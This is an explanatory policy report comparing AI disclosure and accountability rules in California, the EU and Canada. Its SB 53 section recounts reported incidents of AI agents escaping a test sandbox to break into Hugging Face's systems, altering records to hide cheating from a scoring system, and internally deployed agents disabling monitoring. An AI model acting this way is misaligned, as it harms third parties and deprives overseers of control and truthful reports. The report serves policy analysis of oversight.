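American water suppliers improved when they had to tell customers about violations of government limits, but SB 53 lets AI companies set their own limits. Modest minimum requirements, such as testing for certain dangers before extensive internal use, would make the companies' reports easier to compare without requiring legislators to predict the technology in detail.

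Gathering evidence first also makes sense only if somebody eventually acts on it. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers, but the law doesn't require anyone to recommend whether the evidence gathered by then justifies a safety standard.

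## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the duty to report

SB 53 also requires developers to report certain accidents to the state. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks without supervision) left a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could hack, but it had not told them to attack a real company. California's emergency office later concluded that the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, so the public relied mostly on what the two companies chose to publish.

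### What became public, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the main dates:

- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the breach.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
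- 20 July: After an internal alert the day before, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were the attackers.
- 21 July: OpenAI admitted this publicly.
- 29 July: Hugging Face published a technical report, which ran to 23 pages according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier announcement.
- 5 August: OpenAI staff told a security conference that the events leading up to the breach had begun in May.
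- 26 August: OpenAI published a 37-page report, and outside researchers published a 91-page analysis.

No AI law required either company to publish any of this. OpenAI said it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On 24 July, with AI executives demanding details, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, Fortune reported.

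Drawing on OpenAI's August report, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes a 27 June alert about suspicious activity. Staff traced the activity to agents moving through the company's network but decided the test could continue. A month earlier, another team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. The public learned of the June alert two months after OpenAI received it, and OpenAI's report still left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

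### Three researchers and six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

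They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test contributed to their behaviour.

The researchers' scope did not include OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and plans to prevent another incident. It also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI limited the period under study to 26 June through 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the agents' later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems.

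OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the inquiry's scope and terms. The researchers stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

The public learned far more from the inquiry about the agents than about OpenAI. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the researchers did a good job but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. It remained unclear what the company knew and when. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that this was the only external investigation, and that the researchers could not query the main model behind the attack.

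METR also acknowledges that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Any invited investigator faces this pressure, so a developer that can decline an inquiry has a good deal of influence over it, even if the investigators are honest and unpaid.

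### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, which METR summarises in its comparison of AI laws. The July incident clearly falls outside the first three:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, and death or injury results. The agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, but there were no known injuries.
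2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. An autonomous cyberattack can qualify, but nothing published about the July attack suggests deaths or damage near the law's threshold for a catastrophe.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results. OpenAI did lose control, but again without any known injuries.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This requires no injury, but the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception.

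The fourth is much harder to dismiss. Forlini reports that the agents altered records of their own activity to hide their cheating from the test's scoring system. KQED reads the exclusion for evaluations as covering the incident. But OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and a hacking test is probably not also "designed to elicit" deception of the developer.

OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated marker rather than the staff who monitored them. Officials would also have to decide whether the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is a matter of judgement. The state's conclusion is defensible, but the wording did not require it.

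Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The outside researchers' detailed account of the concealment came out 16 days later. The office afterwards told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, replied at the hearing that no frontier company had met SB 53's thresholds when it passed, that this was "no secret", and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Scott Wiener, the law's author, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong, but later told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier, vetoed bill, would have covered the incident. According to Bauer-Kahan's committee,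 amendments to satisfy opponents had tightened several of SB 53's definitions before it passed.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

After announcing a formal investigation, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition. He did not need a critical safety incident to act, because he sued under general laws that apply to any business. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices at issue. The suit is mainly about safety and deception rather than a failure to report. Bonta said at his press conference that companies must not "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards", as quoted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann,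 2026).

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure emerged from the investigation, and no disclosure law had brought it out. Bonta also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about and of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

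OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet tested the allegations.

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to Sabin, and members of Congress demanded records with little success, according to Mission Local. Unlike an invited inquiry, a lawsuit can force a company to answer questions, but it begins after the damage and may take years.

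### Triggers and deadlines elsewhere

METR covers the EU's Code of Practice as well as the American state laws. The code is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains the US securities rule.

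| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | In force in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely as in California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Largely as in California | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
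| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office | Yes, but enforcement began on 2 August |
| US securities rule | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | The public | Yes, for public companies |

All three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

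The New York and Illinois laws probably would not have covered the July incident even if they had been in force, because their definitions of a reportable incident are not noticeably broader than California's. They differ mainly in setting shorter deadlines. The securities rule did not apply to OpenAI, which was not a listed company. Even for listed companies, it would be a poor substitute, because a dangerous loss of control may have little effect on a company's finances. State data-breach laws apply only when certain personal information is exposed.

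The EU's Code comes closest to requiring a report. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and breaking into another company's servers seems to qualify. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. According to Sabin, an internal research model did most of the hacking, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Code covered only Sol's part in the hacking.

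A shorter deadline would have changed little by itself. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on 20 July and told the public the next day, faster than any of these rules required. A shorter deadline would have mattered much more if the reporting period had started with the alert on 27 June. A 72-hour deadline would then have expired on 30 June and a five-day deadline on 2 July, both before the core of the attack began on 8 July. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, at the height of the attack.

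Officials might not have acted on such a report in time, and SB 53 gives them no power to stop a test. But OpenAI would have had to explain the alert in writing, which might have led someone senior to question the decision to continue.

### How much should developers have to report?

The argument for a broader trigger is that incidents without casualties can reveal a weakness before it causes a disaster, and that other companies can learn from them. Within weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic's models had broken into three companies, according to Merken and Scarcella. If one of these developers had reported such an incident earlier, the others could have checked their test environments for the same flaws.

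Voluntary disclosure gives an incomplete picture. Mission Local describes a Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. Goyal and colleagues mention another breach, of Australian government websites. As KQED noted in July, a developer that reports no incidents may still have had some. Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents go unreported.

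A reporting trigger can also be too broad. Models often find unintended ways to score well on a task, and OpenAI describes countering this as a constant effort. If developers had to report every case, officials could miss the serious ones among thousands of trivial ones. But reports of more than 80 losses of control at one company would hardly overwhelm a state agency.

The harder problem is that a duty to report gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. California's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so it may never begin for a company with poor monitoring. Developers' candour can also be used against them. Bonta's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own published finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, and other developers may decide it is safer not to publish such research.

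Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to monitor their tests, as OpenAI has proposed, and by penalising those that miss obvious warnings. They could also promise that a prompt and honest report will not lead to a fine for late reporting.

A two-level system would help manage the volume. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers. A law could require an immediate report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission or disables its monitoring, even if no one is harmed. Periodic summaries would be enough for lesser cases. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack without requiring an immediate report on every model that cheats in a test.

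Congress could set such a rule nationally. Merken and Scarcella describe a pending bill that would make companies report dangerous behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight. SB 53 already allows California to accept reporting under an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of its own.

### Who may read the reports

Under the reporting section of SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a report must give only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU's Code also requires an analysis of the root cause and an account of what the developer did to correct it. Signatories must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

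Members of the public can also file reports in California, so Hugging Face could have told the state about the attack. But the emergency office is required to review only developers' reports and may ignore the rest.

Like the summaries about internal use, these reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a journalist or voter cannot demand a copy. The emergency office and the attorney general are allowed but not required to share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

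Some secrecy is reasonable, because a report may describe a flaw that other attackers could still exploit, and engineers may write more frankly if competitors will not read the report. But these reasons do not justify a permanent exemption. Hugging Face published a detailed account within two weeks of announcing the breach. A law could let officials withhold a report until the developer fixes the flaw, then publish it with redactions.

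From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must send the legislature and the governor anonymised, combined information each year about the incidents it has reviewed. Only a few developers are large enough to have many frontier models, so any useful detail could identify the company, and officials may include very little. If SB 53 had covered the July incident and neither company had spoken, the public might first have learned of it as part of an anonymous total.

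The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether developers comply. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This seems closer to the law's fourth kind of incident than the July attack was, because the agents were in use rather than being tested. The public has no right to find out whether OpenAI reported it to the state.

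### Employees who report what no rule covers

Employees may know about a danger long before it meets any legal definition. According to METR, SB 53 protects California staff who assess or manage risk if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's conduct poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. They can report this to the attorney general, federal authorities, a supervisor or a colleague responsible for risk. Developers must tell them about these rights and give them a way to report anonymously within the company.

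This protection can apply earlier than the duty to report incidents because it doesn't require a death or injury. A risk manager who thought the alert of 27 June pointed to a catastrophe could have gone to the attorney general while the test was still running.

An engineer with no responsibility for risk would have had less protection than a risk manager. California protects all employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, but continuing a test after an alert may not breach any law. Even a risk manager would have needed grounds to fear harm on the catastrophic scale SB 53 describes to be protected under that law, and a break-in at one company might not have seemed serious enough.

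In the EU, a directive protects whistleblowers whose employment contracts fall under EU law, and the AI Office accepts reports through an online tool. Illinois will protect employees who disclose a violation of its AI law in good faith, but it does not specify whom they must tell. METR thinks the protection may cover disclosures to the press or the public. SB 53's list of recipients does not include journalists, so an employee who believes the state has ignored a warning cannot rely on the law for protection if they go to a newspaper.

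## Disclosure to regulators and researchers in the European Union

The European Union relies more on private disclosure to officials than California, which makes developers publish their safety plans. Under the EU's AI Act, developers give the most sensitive information to the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), and the public usually gets only a summary. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, also involves auditors and academic researchers. This approach fits O'Neill's call for accountability to expert readers, but everyone else must rely on those experts.

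### What developers owe the AI Office

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation on it and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, how the company trained and tested it, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training used. OpenAI declined to publish the number of parameters in GPT-4, but it would be legally required to give the Office that figure for a new model if asked.

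Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that could affect the EU's market or society as a whole. METR explains that a model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, though the Office can exempt a model above that line or include one below it. According to the European Commission, developers must notify it when they know they are building such a model, and must assess and reduce the model's risks.

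Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company that has signed the safety chapter sends the AI Office a "safety and security model report" before putting a model with systemic risk on the European market. The report describes the model and its capabilities, how the company identified and analysed the risks, its safeguards and the role of outside evaluators. The company must also justify its view that the remaining risk is acceptable. Bovens expects that kind of justification from an accountable actor, and California's law does not clearly require it.

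The public may see much less than the AI Office does. A signatory must publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and it can redact passages. A company could therefore conclude that it doesn't have to publish one. Europeans can still read the transparency reports that the same developers must publish in California. The AI Office could also compare those public reports with the confidential ones, which no Californian agency is set up to do.

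Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. This protection addresses much of xAI's commercial objection to California's law on training data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the code's safety chapter, but Meta declined and must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

### The first requests

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could only discuss compliance. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined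 up to €600 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. In extreme cases the Commission can also withdraw or recall a model, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September, as quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described them two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send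 another and then fine it for failing to answer.

Virkkunen would not name the recipients. In October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about incidents in which their models hacked other organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, the Office had judged the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. OpenAI's published report on the Hugging Face attack left out the exact instructions the company had given its agents. A journalist who noticed the gap could do little except mention it, but the Office can demand the missing text.

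The Act's exemption for research models may still hinder the AI Office. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Office also has few staff for the work. Its evaluation unit has 36, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A Pour Demain report, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

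There appear to have been no fines so far, but four months is too short a time to judge the Office. The power to fine could go unused, as the FDA's power to fine for missing trial results has.

### Audits that check procedures

The Digital Services Act's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Each year these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children and elections. They must also hire an independent auditor to check whether they comply with the Act. They must publish the risk assessment and the audit report, but may remove confidential passages, which the Commission can still read.

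The first audits revealed little about whether the platforms had become safer. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, write that auditors have mostly checked procedures. For instance, an auditor might confirm that a platform has a process for assessing risks to children without testing what its software recommends to a child. By their account, the only critical report in the first round was on X, Elon Musk's social media platform, which then changed auditors.

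A platform chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. Publishing the audit reports limits this somewhat, because outsiders could see that X changed auditors after receiving a critical report.

Scott and Jahangir (2026) call the reports "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand" in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Their publication, Tech Policy Press, has built a public library of the documents that an AI assistant can search, with references to the original pages. The library makes it easier to compare reports across companies and years, but it cannot recover passages that platforms removed.

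### How researchers obtain data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers study a platform without relying on reports from the company or its auditor. One of the two routes it provides, open since 2023, covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company for this data. They do not need to work at a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data.

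Internal data, such as records of what users reported or the guidelines that moderators follow, requires approval from a public authority. Researchers have been able to apply since October 2025, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. The researcher checks whether public data would be enough.
2. If not, the researcher applies to the national regulator for the DSA, either at home or in the country where the platform has its EU base. The application must show that the data are necessary and proportionate for studying a systemic risk in the EU.
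3. The home regulator can give an opinion, but the regulator in the platform's country decides, normally within about 80 working days. For most large platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
4. If it approves, that regulator sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform can ask for changes if access would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own failed application in *If at first you don't succeed*. They wanted to study whether paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had unfairly promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and received a rejection on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria. Although they worked full time at Dutch universities, they could not prove that they were researchers because their documents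 were not in an official language of the Irish regulator.

The applicants blame themselves for much of this. They had prepared the application like a research grant, and now advise others to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also accept that strict safeguards make sense for data this sensitive. But the safeguards may mean that only well-resourced universities can apply, and a journalist or small campaign group probably could not.

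Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Irish regulator had not yet sent any requests to platforms when the law firm Matheson described the procedure in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, around June. Access may have begun since then, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, wrote in September that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using it to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

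### The decision against X

The first penalty came from the route for public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) sets out the findings. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled applications part time, and X sometimes took more than a month to reply but gave applicants two weeks to do so.

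X also rejected researchers because they were outside the EU or not affiliated with an institution, and its terms barred them from collecting posts with their own software. The Commission ruled that all of this was unlawful. It also held that researchers should not have to pay for access. X had been selling equivalent access to anyone for $5,000 a month or more, so it had little basis for arguing that the data were too sensitive to share.

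In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these faults, which gives the company six months and requires an independent audit. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that the board of national regulators had advised that the plan was insufficient. Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision and that the US Justice Department has applied to support X.

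Better access will help only if the data are reasonably complete, and Bekavac and Palmieri found serious gaps at two other companies. During the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, they used fake accounts to record everything that Instagram's and TikTok's recommendation feeds delivered. They then requested the same posts through the companies' research tools. Meta's tool left out 49.35% of the Instagram posts because they came from accounts with too few followers. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts.

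TikTok's tool also supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of data that its website sends to a user's browser. The missing data included labels showing that TikTok had moderated a post or reduced its reach. A researcher could therefore study what users posted but learn little about what the platform did with it. Bekavac and Palmieri discovered this by comparing the tool's data with their own record, much as readings from the EPA's air monitors revealed doubtful reports from factories.

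### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). From January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess ChatGPT's systemic risks, commission yearly audits and give researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine put the EU users of its search function at 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold for designation.

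It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Many conversations never involve a web search, and the Commission has not designated the chat function separately. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess it anyway, because the DSA extends to "related systems". If they are right, a vetted researcher could ask for internal data on how ChatGPT answers questions about an election or responds to a distressed teenager. Otherwise, most of what people do with the product could remain closed to researchers.

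X's chatbot, Grok, has come under the DSA through X itself. The Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In both cases the law applies because the chatbot is part of a service with a very large audience. A model that a developer uses only internally has no such audience, so the DSA's provisions for auditors and researchers would not cover it.

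### Can anyone check the regulator?

Formally, the AI Office comes close to Bovens's idea of a forum, but voters are involved only indirectly. They depend on the European Parliament to hold the Commission to account, and to do that the Parliament needs to know what the Office knew.

The Hugging Face attack showed how that can fail. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post", as Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Yet Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act. OpenAI may have done so only after the blog post. If it did so earlier, the Commission had information that one of the Parliament's leading specialists on AI lacked.

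Secrecy also weakened the decision against X. The public first read the Commission's detailed reasons in January 2026, when Republicans on a US House committee published a partly redacted copy that they said they had obtained under subpoena, and called it a "secret censorship decision". The Commission has to publish its own version eventually, but the delay let the decision's opponents present it first. Until that copy appeared, researchers also had no clear ruling that platforms could not charge them or demand a university affiliation.

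Political pressure makes the problem harder. If the Commission dropped a case against an American developer and kept the file confidential, outsiders could not tell whether the evidence was weak or the US government had objected. A company that is fined can make the Commission defend its reasons in court, but hardly anyone can sue over its failure to impose a fine.

Defenders of the European design can point to three safeguards. Published summaries are the weakest, because developers write them and can sometimes decide that no summary is needed. EU law on access to documents is broader, allowing any EU citizen or resident to request a document the Commission holds, and to complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court if it refuses. But the Commission may refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest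 in disclosure. A model report could easily fall under either exception. Requests are more likely to produce records of how the AI Office works, such as how often it questions what developers send.

Vetted researchers are the most promising safeguard, because Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets them examine a company's data and publish what they find without waiting for the regulator to act. The AI Act gives them no comparable right, and nobody outside the Commission can use Article 40 to check a developer's claim that its model is safe enough to sell. Extending Article 40 to safety tests would be difficult because some of the results could help an attacker, and Goanta and Iamnitchi's experience suggests that approval would be slow.

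As a simpler step, the AI Office could immediately start publishing annual figures on how many model reports it had received, how many it had queried, how many models it had tested itself and what changes it had required. These totals would not reveal trade secrets, and the European Medicines Agency already publishes the share of drug trials with missing results. A few members of the European Parliament could also read the full reports in a secure room, as Lazar suggests for information that is too dangerous to publish.

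## Impact assessments in Canada and Colorado

The same AI model can sort a company's invoices or help an officer decide who may enter a country. The developer's safety plan is a poor guide to how the model will affect people at the border, because the danger there comes mostly from how it is used. An impact assessment starts from the use, and whoever proposes a project states in advance whom it may harm and how they will limit the harm.

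Impact assessments are modeled on the environmental impact statement. Under a law that took effect in 1970, a US federal agency planning a dam, for example, must first describe the foreseeable damage and compare alternatives. Agencies have traditionally published a draft, invited comments and answered them in the final version. The agency does not have to choose the least harmful option, but opponents can sue if the statement leaves out something important.

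Timing is a familiar weakness of impact assessments. The Scottish Government's literature review *Impact assessment in governments* found several studies in which the assessment came after officials had made the key decisions. Most AI impact assessments have another weakness, because they keep the written statement but omit the public's chance to respond to it.

### Canada's questionnaire

Only 18% of countries require public disclosure of the algorithmic systems their governments use, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). Canada is one of them. Since April 2020, federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any new system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a person, such as whether to grant a visa. They must publish the result before using the system. The rule is a binding government policy rather than an act of parliament.

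The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire. Answers to 65 questions about risk add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Another 41 questions, about safeguards, produce a mitigation score of at most 77. The level then follows in three steps:

1. If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the raw score stands.
2. If it is 80% or more, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score.
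3. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines the impact level.

Each level carries its own duties. The table lists the main ones from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in June 2025.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Notice | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
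| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | None | Software may decide alone | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | Software may decide alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | Notice and published documentation | A human | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | Notice and published documentation | A human | Treasury Board |

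The expert can be an official from another government body or a paid contractor, so the review need not be very independent. The department must publish the review or a summary. From Level II upwards, it must also explain the main reasons to anyone who is refused a benefit.

Level I imposes few requirements. One system at that level identifies unemployment benefit claims where a recalculation would probably change nothing, so that staff can skip them. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the system list as a safeguard that officers will do the recalculation if the claimant asks about the file. But Level I does not require that claimants be told about the system, and those who have never heard of it have little reason to ask.

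### One assessment, point by point

Canada's Phoenix payroll system left federal employees with a long backlog of pay problems. The department responsible, Public Services and Procurement Canada, built a prototype AI assistant that reads a case, compares it with the rules and recommends steps to a compensation agent, who makes the decision. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* gives the prototype a raw score of 54 and a mitigation score of 37.

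The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's earlier version of the tool had lower maximum scores, 126 for impact and 46 for mitigation, and the published result is consistent with them. The assistant's mitigation score was 80.4% of the maximum, just enough to qualify for a 15% deduction from its impact score of 54. The deduction lowered the impact score to 46, or 37% of the maximum, which placed the assistant in Level II. It would have been in Level II even without the deduction, since 54 is 43% of the maximum.

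Of the 54 points in the risk score, 31 came from questions about data, such as whether the system connects to other IT systems. Six came from the five questions about effects on people's rights, dignity, health and finances, and on the environment. Two of those six were added for a benefit, since the department reported a "moderate" effect on health and explained that the tool would make the agents' work less stressful.

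The department rated the effect on economic interests as "little to no impact" and wrote about cost savings and faster service. It did not discuss the risk that an employee could be paid the wrong amount because an agent trusted bad advice, though it noted elsewhere that agents can correct mistakes. The prototype was running on synthetic data, which partly excuses these answers. The 15% deduction for good safeguards is harder to justify, because the department had answered "No" when asked whether it planned a process for employees to challenge a decision.

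In other cases the deduction changes the system's level. Suppose a system has a raw score of 90 on today's scale, or 53% of 169, which puts it in Level III. With a mitigation score of 61 out of 77 (79%), it stays there. With 62 (80.5%), its score drops to 76.5, or 45%, which puts it in Level II. The department then no longer needs a human to make the final decision or approval from its own head. Most of the safeguard questions in the pay assessment begin with "Will", so the department can earn the extra mitigation point by promising a safeguard. The same deduction would lower any system with a raw score between about 86 and 99 from Level III to Level II.

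The instructions also tell officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards but not for questions about risk, where a department that has not found out how long the harm from a bad decision would last gets the same score as one that knows the harm would be brief.

These are real faults, but outsiders can find them with simple arithmetic because Canada asks every department the same questions and publishes the points for each answer. No one can check a safety framework under California's SB 53 this way.

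### How many systems, and how candidly

Departments were slow to submit assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that only one had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* found 18 in 2024, five years after the directive's launch. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 by that August, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

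Some impact assessments came late. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the only assessment the witness knew of for ArriveCAN, the pandemic border app, appeared a year and a half after the app did.

Nobody outside government can turn these counts into a compliance rate. In November 2025 Canada published a register of its AI systems, which *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed in full. The register lists 409 systems from 42 of more than 200 federal bodies. But 86% of the systems are for internal use, and many of those probably make no decision about anyone and need no assessment. Canada has no list of the systems that do need one, whereas researchers could work out who had failed to report a clinical trial because the trial registry showed when each result was due.

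The register also leaves out much of what an affected person would want to know. About a quarter of entries do not specify what data the system uses. One border agency tool draws on 28 banks of personal information to flag high-risk travellers and goods. Das and colleagues found that entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or spot its errors, a result they describe as "visibility without contestability". Their study covers only what departments wrote, so it cannot show how well the systems work.

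The assessments can reveal just as little. In IRCC (2023), the immigration department warned that it might withhold a system's rules from the public to protect the integrity of the immigration system. Withholding them may be justified, since applicants could game published rules. But applicants then cannot find out which rule the system applied, and Lazar thinks people are owed at least that information. For such cases, Lazar proposes a confidential explanation to elected representatives, but the directive does not include this.

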